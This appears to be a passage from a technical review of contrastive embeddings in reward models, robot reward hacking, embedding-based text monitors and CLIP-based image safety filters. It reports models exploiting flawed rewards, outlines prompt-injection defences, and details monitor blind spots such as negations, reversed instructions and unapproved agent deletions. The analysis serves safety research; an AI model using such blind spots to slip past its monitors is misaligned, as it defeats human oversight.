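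Yao and colleagues also compared training methods under an extreme reward given for a single stock refusal. GRPO was the most resistant overall, but models trained with it still exploited the reward in 48 to 53 percent of their answers. Comparing outputs within a group evidently does not prevent reward hacking.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead, a failure that a rising success rate can hide. Neither of their two main rewards was a contrastive similarity score. Robometer estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction, and RoboReward-8B rates the attempt from 1 to 5. As a control, they trained on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened.

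| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8 percent before training, 24 percent after training on Robometer and 10 percent after training on the simulator's record.

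The exponential formula explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. When training is gentle, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than the average for the outcomes it can replace. Here most early attempts failed without opening any drawer far enough. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so training replaced the low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent when the failure was a wrong drawer.

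The study's contrastive reward was LIV, which scores the last frame by its cosine similarity to the instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested it in a more limited setup, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sources of randomness for an otherwise frozen robot controller. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a blue cube nearby. The table combines four training runs per reward, each with 64 test attempts.

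| Training | Red cube stacked | Blue cube stacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 28% |
| LIV | 6% | 69% |
| Actual success | 88% | 7% |

The robot's behaviour changed drastically while LIV's average score rose by less than 0.01, so a very small bias in the score was enough to cause the change. Training on actual success lowered the LIV score in all four runs.

LIV was not always this harmful. When the other cube was nearly red, the same four training runs did not clearly increase wrong stacks. In six runs on the drawer task, LIV did not clearly increase wrong-drawer failures or reliably increase successes. Across all cases in the limited setup, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 4 of 14 with LIV and 7 of 15 with Robometer. The study therefore gives no reason to think that contrastive rewards are more exploitable than rewards from larger models that process the video and instruction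 together.

Luo, Xu and colleagues turned the formula into a test that developers can run before training. They let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and check whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The test predicted correctly in all nine studies that trained the full controller, and seven of those predictions came before training. It should work equally well for CLIP scores, since it requires only scores and labels.

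One fix is to return every object not named in the instruction to its original position in the simulator, render the scene again and score the new frames. With this change to Robometer, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The researchers recommend training reward models with hard negatives that show the right action on the wrong object.

A different approach is to limit what a weak reward can do. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe rewards based on embedding similarity as very noisy and often poorly aligned with the intended goal. They keep a simple, reliable reward for completing the task and use a model's rating of each state, $\Phi$, only as a guide. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

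$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which training discounts later rewards. Over a whole attempt the intermediate ratings cancel. If the final state has a rating of zero, the total extra reward depends only on the starting state, so no behaviour can gain from it. A poor rating can slow learning but cannot change which behaviour is best. Müller and Kudenko learned the ratings from a small vision–language model's preferences between images, but the guarantee would also cover CLIP scores. It does require a separate, reliable signal that the task is complete, which Rocamonde and colleagues' poses lacked.

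### Reward models trained on human preferences

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Let $r_w$ be the reward of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss is

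$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) = -\log \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This is InfoNCE with one negative, with the reward in place of the similarity divided by the temperature. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) gets the same formula by starting from an InfoNCE loss over many answers and reducing their number to two, and *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) also points out the similarity.

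The failures of CLIP's similarity score do not automatically carry over to reward models. Unlike CLIP, a typical reward model is a language model that encodes the prompt and one answer together, as a cross-encoder. It has no shared embedding space in which prompts and answers must line up, and its loss does not spread representations evenly. The rejected answer also responds to the same prompt, so it is usually a harder negative than a random caption.

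One property of the loss does carry over. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.313, and if they are 7 and 6 it is exactly the same. Anything that adds equally to both rewards cancels. To see what this means for a feature that both answers share, suppose the last layer computes $r = v^{\top}h + b$, where $h$ is the model's representation of the prompt and answer, $v$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. With $d = r_w - r_l$, the gradient for the weights is

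$$\nabla_v L = (\sigma(d) - 1)(h_w - h_l)$$

Suppose $h$ has three numbers, for correct arithmetic, politeness and invented citations. If the preferred answer is (1, 1, 1) and the rejected one is (0, 1, 1), the difference is (1, 0, 0), so this pair changes only the weight for arithmetic. If the two answers in every training pair match on whether they contain invented citations, training never changes the weight for invented citations. The model may later have to use that untrained weight to compare an answer that has them with one that doesn't.

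This resembles Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2, under which optimal encoders suppress a feature held constant across a batch. Here, though, the loss leaves the feature's weight undetermined rather than pushing the model to discard the feature. The cancellation is also exact only in the last layer, since earlier layers may mix a shared feature with others that differ. A feature shared within one pair may well differ in another, so much depends on which answers the developers pair up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a model about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

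The derivation concerns features that are exactly equal, but the formula above also implies that the last layer's update shrinks as $h_w$ and $h_l$ get closer, even when the model ranks the pair wrongly. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Among pairs with a similar gap in reward, gradients over the whole model were larger when the two representations were further apart. Reasoning problems had the closest pairs and the weakest gradients, because a correct solution and a flawed one may differ in a single step.

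Xie and colleagues then weighted each pair in inverse proportion to this distance. Across four combinations of model and training data, accuracy on reasoning problems rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points, and the overall average rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. The gains came mostly from pairs with similar representations, as the explanation predicts. On RM-Bench, a harder test of fine distinctions, overall accuracy rose only from 57.9 to 59.0 percent, so weak gradients are at most part of the difficulty. The models had only two or three billion parameters.

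InfoNCE has the same weakness. With one negative, the gradient for the anchor's embedding is

$$\frac{p}{\tau}\,(z^- - z^+)$$

where $p$ is the negative's share and $z^-$ and $z^+$ are the embeddings of the negative and the partner. If CLIP's text encoder gives "left" and "right" captions almost the same embedding, a reversed caption in the batch raises the loss but gives the image encoder very little correction. This may be one reason why hard negatives often teach an encoder less than the size of the loss would suggest.

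## Monitors that compare text embeddings

A monitor checks the text that enters or leaves a language model, or the log of an AI agent's actions, and flags anything that looks harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) lists the main kinds in use: classifiers fine-tuned for the task, language models that reason over a written policy, and probes on the protected model's own activations. Using a ready-made text encoder instead takes fewer resources, but its embeddings have the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

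### Two designs

One design stores the embeddings $b_1, \dots, b_m$ of known-bad examples and flags a new text $x$ if it is similar enough to the nearest one:

$$\max_i\, s(x, b_i) \ge t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. Developers can add a new example without retraining anything. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses a version of this design that averages the distances to several known-harmful prompts, though it compares a language model's first-token probabilities instead of text embeddings. It stores only harmful prompts because harmless ones vary too widely.

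The other design trains a small classifier on frozen embeddings. In its simplest form, it is a linear probe that flags a text with embedding $x$ if $\sigma(w^{\top}x + c) \ge t$, where $w$ and $c$ are learned. It can therefore pick up information in the embedding that the similarity score doesn't reflect.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested seven classifiers on embeddings from BGE-small, an encoder with 33 million parameters that outputs 384 numbers. They trained the classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts and 13,000 harmless ones. The test set had 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections and 2,000 harmless ones. The table shows four of the classifiers at the default threshold of 0.25.

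| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Flagged prompts that were harmful | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (HistGradientBoosting) | 95.9% | 95.2% | 70 ms |
| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 95.8% | 95.1% | 55 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 53 ms |
| Five nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 89 ms |

The method in the last row is the closest to the first design, although its neighbours include both harmless and harmful prompts. It missed nearly three times as many harmful prompts as logistic regression on the same embeddings.

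The abstract's headline result, 95.9 percent accuracy in 37.6 milliseconds, combines the accuracy of one classifier with the speed of another. The false-alarm figures are also inconsistent. If 95.2 percent of flagged prompts were harmful, some harmless prompts must have scored above the threshold. But the paper also reports that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, which would mean there were no false alarms.

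The choice of data may also have made the task too easy. All the harmless prompts came from one collection, AlpacaEval, so a classifier could do well by recognising that collection's style. 800 of the harmful test prompts came from a Bengali collection, and their language alone could help a classifier identify them. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a small safety test that a simple word-frequency classifier solved as well as a probe did. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues did not report such a baseline.

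### A layered filter

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings at two points in a larger system. The system protects chatbots that answer from retrieved documents against *prompt injection*, in which a message or document contains instructions meant to override the operator's.

The first layer checks the user's message with a list of known patterns and a classifier built on a fine-tuned version of MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, so the embeddings are not frozen. The second layer labels each piece of text by its source and tells the language model to prioritize the operator's instructions. The third layer blocks an answer if its cosine similarity to the operator's confidential instructions is at least 0.85, and raises an alert if its cosine distance from a typical acceptable answer exceeds 0.40. It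 also runs Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to detect unsafe content.

The dataset had 5,080 samples, of which 508 formed the test set. Averaged over three language models, the attack success rate fell from 71.4 to 11.3 percent. The system blocked or altered 4.8 percent of harmless queries and added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds.

Some of these results are less informative than they look, because the filter and the evaluation used the same criteria. A leak of the confidential instructions counted as successful only if its cosine similarity to them was at least 0.85, which is also the cutoff the filter uses to block leaks. Llama Guard 2 was both part of the filter and the judge of whether an answer was unsafe. The overall false-alarm rate is also odd, because it is lower than the first layer's 5.1 percent, and adding checks should not lower it.

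### Speed and near-copies

Speed is the main attraction of both designs. Reflex-Guard's encoder takes about 35 milliseconds per prompt, and the fastest classifier adds two milliseconds. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) measured average times of 0.4 to 2.2 seconds for general-purpose language models given a simple moderation prompt, and up to 8.9 seconds when the models reasoned step by step. A small encoder can also run on the operator's own hardware, so the operator doesn't have to send private messages to an outside service.

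Embeddings are good at recognising a topic or a near-copy of a known text, because contrastive training rewards both. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues found that leaks of confidential instructions were the easiest attacks to stop. They attribute this to the similarity check, which is good at catching nearly word-for-word copies. Their shared cutoff makes the result look better than it should, but the explanation is plausible. Other attacks change how the chatbot behaves without making it repeat any particular text, so measuring similarity does little to help the monitor detect them.

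### Deleted with or without approval

A monitor for AI agents may need to distinguish actions that differ only in whether someone approved them. In an invented example, the monitor has stored one known-bad log line. The first number of each embedding records the topic, the second records which files the agent deleted, and the third records whether someone approved the action.

| Log line | Embedding before scaling | Similarity to the known-bad line |
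|---|---|---|
| "Agent deleted the backups without approval" (known bad) | (1, 0, 0.1) | 1.00 |
| "Agent deleted the backups with approval" | (1, 0, −0.1) | 0.98 |
| "Agent deleted the reports without approval" | (1, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.96 |

A threshold of 0.95 flags both new lines, and a threshold of 0.99 flags neither. A threshold of 0.97 flags only the approved deletion. No threshold flags only the unapproved one, because the approved deletion is more similar to the stored line. Storing an unapproved deletion of every kind of file would fix the problem in this small example, but real logs vary in far more ways than the kind of file.

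A linear classifier that uses only the third number gets both lines right. For this to work on real logs, the encoder must record approval in much the same way for every action, and the training data must include approved and unapproved versions of similar actions. If every bad example mentions a deletion and no harmless one does, the classifier can learn to flag deletions and ignore approval. A line such as "deleted the backups with approval and the reports without" is harder to classify, because the embedding must also record which deletion had approval.

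The similarities in the example are realistic. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared a headline with its negation and with a paraphrase. BGE-small, the encoder in Reflex-Guard, gave the negation a similarity of 0.95 and the paraphrase 0.89. Over a larger set of sentences, eight encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations raised this to 82 percent without changing the encoders, so the embeddings contained some information about negation that the ordinary similarity score underweighted.

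### What a trained classifier can recover

In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Moghadasi (2026) compared similarity scores with linear probes on eleven encoders, using sentences that express a positive or negative opinion. The best probe identified the opinion 91.3 percent of the time. But on average, two sentences with the same opinion were only 0.003 to 0.064 more similar than two with opposite opinions. Even with a small average gap, sentences with the same opinion can still rank above the others, so Moghadasi also used each sentence to search for others with the same opinion. The encoder with the best probe did poorly on this test too.

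A trained classifier would therefore be much better than a similarity threshold at finding complaints, for example. The results were worse for properties closer to what a safety monitor looks for. On tweets, compared with always giving the more common answer, Moghadasi's probe of one 2026 encoder was 0.3 points more accurate at detecting offensive language and 1.6 points less accurate at detecting hate speech. Moghadasi concludes that the embeddings do not represent these properties, but a failed linear probe cannot establish that, and accuracy can hide a modest ability to rank texts. Still, these results are far below Reflex-Guard's, possibly because all the texts were tweets, so a probe could not succeed by recognising which collection a text came from.

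### Tests on reversed instructions

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) is the most direct test of a cosine threshold on reversed meanings. It examined a guard already in use that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. The guard raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two versions falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

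Resetting the threshold would not have helped much. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) never exceeded 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Frias also tried five thresholds from existing software with nine encoder configurations on a separate set of 80 sentence pairs. The median balanced accuracy was 52.5 percent and the best was 70 percent.

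Part of the problem is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing many. A similarity score that mostly tracks wording will therefore rank reversals as closer to the original than paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time. Some encoders therefore detect reversals, but changes in wording can easily affect the score more. The study is small, with ten original sentences per task and labels from one person.

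There appears to be no published test of either monitor design on role-swapped sentences, such as "the agent overruled the operator" and "the operator overruled the agent", or of whether a harm classifier on frozen embeddings, such as Reflex-Guard's, separates texts that differ only by a negation. The failures on NevIR and the binding experiments give reason to expect monitors to have trouble with such texts, but they did not test monitors.

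Monitors that process the full text have been tested on cases similar to the log example. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight monitors on scenarios in which an agent requests the same operation with and without valid permission. Two of them, both language models given the authorisation policy, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, a language model that checks for fixed categories of harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. The text contained the information needed, but a monitor also has to check for the right property.

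### The Semantic Illusion

Some monitors use embeddings to detect answers that a chatbot has made up, on the assumption that an answer faithful to the retrieved documents will be similar to at least one of them. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested this with a score that gives equal weight to three measures: the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the nearest document, the output of a model that judges whether the documents support the answer, and a comparison of individual tokens. Sinha used known fabrications to set the threshold so that the detector would catch about 95 percent of new ones.

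| Test | Source of the fabricated answers | Fabrications caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Correct answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

A detector that flagged 94.5 percent of answers at random would also flag 94.5 percent of the faithful ones. The real detector was therefore worse than random on HaluEval and only slightly better on RAGTruth. It did better on WikiBio, but 92 percent of the 238 passages there contained fabrications, so the 50 percent figure comes from at most about 19 faithful passages.

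The synthetic test was easy because an answer swapped in from another question usually differs in content from the document. A language model's fabrication tends to stay on topic and get a detail wrong. Good results on swapped answers are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in use.

Sinha also tested other methods on HaluEval. Embedding distance alone flagged every faithful answer, both with BGE-base and with a much larger encoder from OpenAI. A cross-encoder flagged 99 percent of them, so neither the contrastive loss nor embedding the two texts separately can be the whole cause of these false alarms. But that cross-encoder was a search reranker, which scores relevance, and a fabricated answer can be highly relevant to a document that contradicts it. A combination of two models trained to judge whether one text supports another flagged 57 percent of the faithful answers.

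GPT-4o-mini, asked directly whether each answer was faithful, caught 67 percent of the fabrications and flagged 7 percent of the faithful answers. To catch the same share of fabrications, the embedding detector would have had to flag about 78 percent of the faithful answers. Sinha concludes that embeddings cannot access the relevant information. The experiments support that conclusion only for similarity scores, because Sinha did not train a classifier on the embeddings.

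### False alarms from harmless text

A question about treating a poisoning victim shares its topic and many of its words with a question about poisoning someone. Kumar and colleagues tested 22 monitor configurations on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in this way. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells some of the monitors tested, and they do not say that any of them compares embeddings. The results therefore show how common it is for monitors to mistake such prompts for harmful ones, but they can't show whether embedding-based monitors do so more or less often than others.

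On one set of such prompts, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with 1 as the best) ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. Monitors that rarely flagged harmless text could miss most attacks. Microsoft's Azure service scored 1.00 on another set of harmless prompts but only 0.01 on one set of harmful ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same harmless prompts from 0.96 to 0.82.

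False alarms matter more in deployment than in a balanced test, because most real prompts are harmless. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent for logistic regression. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones. At the reported rates, the monitor would catch 95 of them and raise about 5,400 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be for harmful prompts.

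Such a monitor could still be useful as a first stage. If a slower language model checked only the flagged prompts, it would process about 5.5 percent of the traffic. It could dismiss many of the false alarms, but it would not receive the five harmful prompts that the first stage missed.

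## Image safety classifiers built on contrastive encoders

An image safety filter classifies pictures as safe or unsafe to show, store or use for training. Many common filters use CLIP embeddings. *InGuard* (2026) lists two: the checker built into the image generator Stable Diffusion, which looks for sexual content, and a small classifier that scores images in web collections such as LAION-5B. How much CLIP's blind spots affect a filter depends on how the filter uses the embedding.

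### Three designs

The simplest design is a concept threshold, which resembles a text monitor that stores known-bad examples. Developers embed a list of forbidden concepts with CLIP's text encoder, and the filter flags an image if its similarity to any concept reaches that concept's threshold. Stable Diffusion's checker has 20 concepts, including "nude" and "porn". This design misses anything the encoder or its pooling step discarded, as well as anything that remains in the embedding but that the concept comparisons don't detect. More precise wording may not help, since the results of Kargi and colleagues with false details suggest that "a man threatening a child" could easily match a picture of a man playing with a child.

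A second design trains a classifier on the frozen embedding, as some text monitors do. In principle, the classifier's accuracy suffers only if the encoder has discarded relevant information, though in practice it also needs suitable training examples.

Q16, a popular filter, is an example of the second design, though it resembles the first. It compares the image's embedding $u$ with two text embeddings, $a$ for acceptable and $b$ for objectionable, and flags the image if $u^{\top}b > u^{\top}a$. This is equivalent to $u^{\top}(b-a) > 0$, a linear classifier with weights $b-a$. Training adjusts both text embeddings freely, so they need not match any words.

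The third design fine-tunes the encoder so that it embeds unsafe inputs near safe ones. A search for something harmful then returns something harmless, without a separate detector. Fine-tuning could also teach the encoder details that the original discarded, if the training pairs require them. But where the original encoder gives a harmful and a harmless image nearly the same embedding, training will tend to move both. The method also deliberately removes information that distinguishes unsafe inputs from safe ones, so a fine-tuned encoder is a poor basis for a classifier that detects harmful content.

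### UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight filters on about 10,000 images from LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The images came from searches for 158 keywords in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's content policy. Annotators labelled 4,048 of them as unsafe and 6,098 as safe. They agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement).

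All of the five conventional filters except NudeNet use CLIP: Q16, MultiHeaded, Stable Diffusion's checker and LAION's NSFW Detector. The other three systems were vision–language models that received the image and a written definition of unsafe content. The table gives F1 scores, including that of the best CLIP-based filter in each category.

| Category | Best CLIP-based filter | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
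|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.785 (Stable Diffusion) | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 (Q16) | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.839 |
| Deception | 0.652 (Q16) | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.673 |
| Violence | 0.648 (Q16) | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Political | 0.600 (MultiHeaded) | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 (Q16) | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.780 |
| Hate | 0.533 (Q16) | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.423 |
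| Health | 0.498 (Q16) | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 (Q16) | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 |
| Harassment | 0.475 (Q16) | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.681 |
| Spam | none | 0.054 | 0.490 | 0.537 |

GPT-4V beat the best CLIP-based filter in every category the filters covered except hate and health. The two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, had overall F1 scores of 0.549 and 0.559. Both are slightly below the 0.57 that a filter would get by flagging every image, since about 40 percent of the images were unsafe.

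The scores are hard to compare across categories, because F1 also depends on how common unsafe images are. If a share $p$ of the images is unsafe, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2p(1-m)}{2p(1-m) + pm + (1-p)f}$$

In the hate category, Qu and colleagues report that Q16 missed 30.6 percent of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4 percent and wrongly flagged 42.5 percent. Combined with the F1 scores in the table, each model's error rates imply that only about 16 percent of the images were unsafe. If half had been unsafe, the same error rates would give both models an F1 score of about 0.75. Much of the category's apparent difficulty therefore comes from the small share of hateful images in the test.

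### Roles, objects and nudity

If missing binding caused many filter errors, the filters should do worse on categories that depend on who does what to whom than on those marked by an object or by nudity. As expected, the CLIP-based filters did best on sexual content and worst on harassment. But they did almost as badly on self-harm, which need not involve a second person, and on hate, which is often marked by a symbol. Their results on violence, which usually involves two people, fell in between.

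GPT-4V outperformed Q16 by a large margin on harassment (0.206), but the margin was just as large on illegal activity. LLaVA, which like Q16 uses a CLIP image encoder but takes every patch vector as input, did much worse than Q16 on harassment.

The categories were not designed to answer this question. A violent picture often contains a weapon or blood, which a filter can recognise without identifying who is attacking whom. Qu and colleagues also had to judge from each filter's documentation which categories it covered. Q16 learned to recognise "morally negative" images, so some of its errors on harassment may come from a different definition.

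### Newer comparisons

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares several of the same filters with the researchers' own vision–language model on image collections that each contain one kind of harm. Some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, which sells AI safety products. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Collection | NSFW Detector | MultiHeaded | Q16 | SafeVision |
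|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 85.2 | 82.5 | 6.5 | 96.9 |
| Violence | 15.1 | 44.9 | 63.9 | 87.7 |
| Weapons | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 96.8 |
| People with guns | 0.0 | 24.2 | 13.9 | 74.0 |
| Cigarettes | 1.8 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 97.0 |

The scores of zero come from filters that were never trained on that kind of content, so they are not evidence of a blind spot in CLIP. They also suggest that the collections contain only harmful images, because a filter that flagged nothing would score above zero if any images were harmless. If so, the comparison would not measure false alarms.

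Q16 did far worse on images of people with guns than on images of weapons alone. A detector built only to find weapons also dropped, from 74.2 to 44.7 percent, so the images of people with guns are probably harder in general. Q16's drop therefore doesn't by itself show that it fails to combine a person with an object.

CLIP-based filters have also lost much of their speed advantage. In 2024, GPT-4V took about 3 seconds to classify an image. SafeVision took 0.065 seconds when it gave only a label, compared with 0.096 seconds for NSFW Detector, though Xu and colleagues had optimised the code for SafeVision, their own model.

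Contrastive encoders can still influence such a model through its training data. Xu and colleagues used a fine-tuned SigLIP model to select possibly harmful images from LAION-400M, so any that the SigLIP model failed to select were left out of the training set.

Vision–language models do not always classify unsafe images well. In *SingGuard* (2026), the best model on UnsafeBench, GuardReasoner-VL, has an F1 score of 0.842, but Llama Guard 3 Vision scores only 0.188 on violent images and 0.0025 on weapons. *SingGuard* attributes such low scores to a lack of balanced image training.

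### Moving unsafe inputs

Safe-CLIP is the best-known example of the third design. Each training example contains a safe image, a safe caption, and an unsafe version of each. The main loss, InfoNCE, pairs the unsafe image with the safe caption and treats the other safe captions in the batch as negatives. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this loss. Some of the negatives would be equally good replacements, and the assigned safe caption is sometimes a poor match. In one example, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and the assigned safe caption describes a cake next to some fruit.

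SafeR-CLIP instead uses the safe caption most similar to the unsafe one, such as a child sitting at a table with food. The only negative is the unsafe caption. If $v^*$ is the embedding of the unsafe image, $t^*$ that of its caption and $\hat{t}$ that of the chosen safe caption, the loss for the image encoder is

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{\cos(v^*,\,t^*) - \cos(v^*,\,\hat{t})}\big)$$

This loss is InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1. Additional terms pull unsafe inputs towards safe ones of the same kind and keep safe inputs near their original embeddings. Training starts with the pairs whose captions are most alike.

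The table shows how often each encoder, given an unsafe caption, retrieved the matching safe image from a set of 1,000 new examples. It also shows each encoder's average accuracy at ordinary classification on 11 datasets.

| Encoder | Safe image retrieved | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.8% | 74.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe data only | 4.6% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 35.4% | 52.2% |
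| SafeR-CLIP | 79.5% | 60.2% |

SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 of the 22 points of accuracy that Safe-CLIP had lost. Yousaf and colleagues lost half of the remaining 14 points even when they fine-tuned on safe data alone, so moving unsafe inputs accounts for only about half of the remaining loss. The retrieval test suits the method because its safe and unsafe captions are unusually similar. On an older test whose captions match less closely, SafeR-CLIP scored 27.9 percent and Safe-CLIP scored 14.5 percent.

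Results on real unsafe photographs conflict. Yousaf and colleagues report that these photographs retrieved unsafe text 3 to 19 percent of the time with SafeR-CLIP and 92 to 96 percent with CLIP. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, ran a similar test with different captions and got 53 to 70 percent for SafeR-CLIP and 41 to 66 percent for CLIP. When unsafe text was used to retrieve images, SafeR-CLIP returned almost no unsafe photographs. Poppi and colleagues were testing a competing method, but the conflict suggests that SafeR-CLIP's protection depends on which captions are available.

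ShieldCLIP labels the text and image of each generated pair separately. Earlier training sets treated every generated "unsafe" example as harmful, although a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. In nearly half of ShieldCLIP's pairs, the text, the image or both were harmless. Training moves only the embeddings of the harmful parts. With ShieldCLIP, real unsafe photographs retrieved unsafe text at most 0.4 percent of the time.

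Such encoders make a system worse at describing what is in a picture. When Poppi and colleagues connected LLaVA to the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA described a sink full of red liquid that appeared to be blood. With ShieldCLIP, LLaVA described a sink filled with water. That may be acceptable in a captioning tool, but it would be a serious error in a system meant to report injuries.

### Comparing a prompt with two sets of concepts

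Image generators can also screen the prompt before generating an image. A concept threshold flags any prompt close enough to one harmful concept, even if the prompt is closer to many harmless ones. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompt with both harmful and harmless concepts.

Their system passes the frozen CLIP text embedding through a small network trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then finds the prompt's 11 nearest neighbours among stored harmful examples and its nearest harmless ones, and combines the similarities within each set. A second small network turns the two results into a safety score. If the score indicates a risk, the system generates the image but blurs the regions that most resemble the harmful concepts.

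A hypothetical request for a "nude-coloured sofa" might have a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest harmful concept, so a filter with a threshold of 0.55 would wrongly flag it. If its similarity averages 0.3 to the neighbouring harmful concepts and 0.5 to the harmless ones, comparing the two sets would classify it as harmless.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system only on nudity. The full system eliminated 92.8 percent of the nudity that a detector found in unprotected output. When they removed only the first network, leaving the ordinary CLIP similarities, the system eliminated 83.2 percent. This suggests that the text embeddings contain some relevant information that their similarities do not fully reflect.

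The size of the gain is uncertain, because the main results give 99.5 percent for the full system on the same prompts. It is also hard to explain why a version that blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5 percent of the nudity, when the system reportedly flags about 99 percent of these prompts.

Comparing sets may reduce false alarms caused by a single word, but it cannot recover a relation that the text embedding lacks. If two prompts differ only in who is hurting whom and have nearly the same embedding, they will also have nearly the same neighbours.

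### From blind spots to filter errors

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring how an encoder's weaknesses lead to filter errors. The researchers used an image editor to change one detail of an unsafe picture, such as an insulting gesture or symbol, to make the picture safe. After automatic and human checks, they had 1,510 pairs.

The CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5 gave the two versions of an edited picture more similar embeddings than it gave ordinary safe and unsafe images, even when each ordinary image was matched with the most similar one of the opposite label. Across all these pairs, LLaVA made more errors on the more similar ones.

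The measured link is only a correlation. A smaller edit raises the similarity and may also be harder for any model to notice. LLaVA, which is not one of the three designs, had an overall accuracy of 67.3 percent on the original collection and 67.1 percent on the edited pairs, although the share of unsafe images it caught fell from 51.2 to 43.6 percent.

Helbling and colleagues tested the second design in another experiment. They trained linear probes on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and two other encoders, with between 2 and 32 images per class. Adding the edited safe versions to the training data improved the probes' results on ordinary images. The edits work like hard negatives, helping the classifier learn which detail makes a picture unsafe. The experiment did not measure how well the probes separated the safe and unsafe versions of a picture, and the added images also made the training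 set larger.

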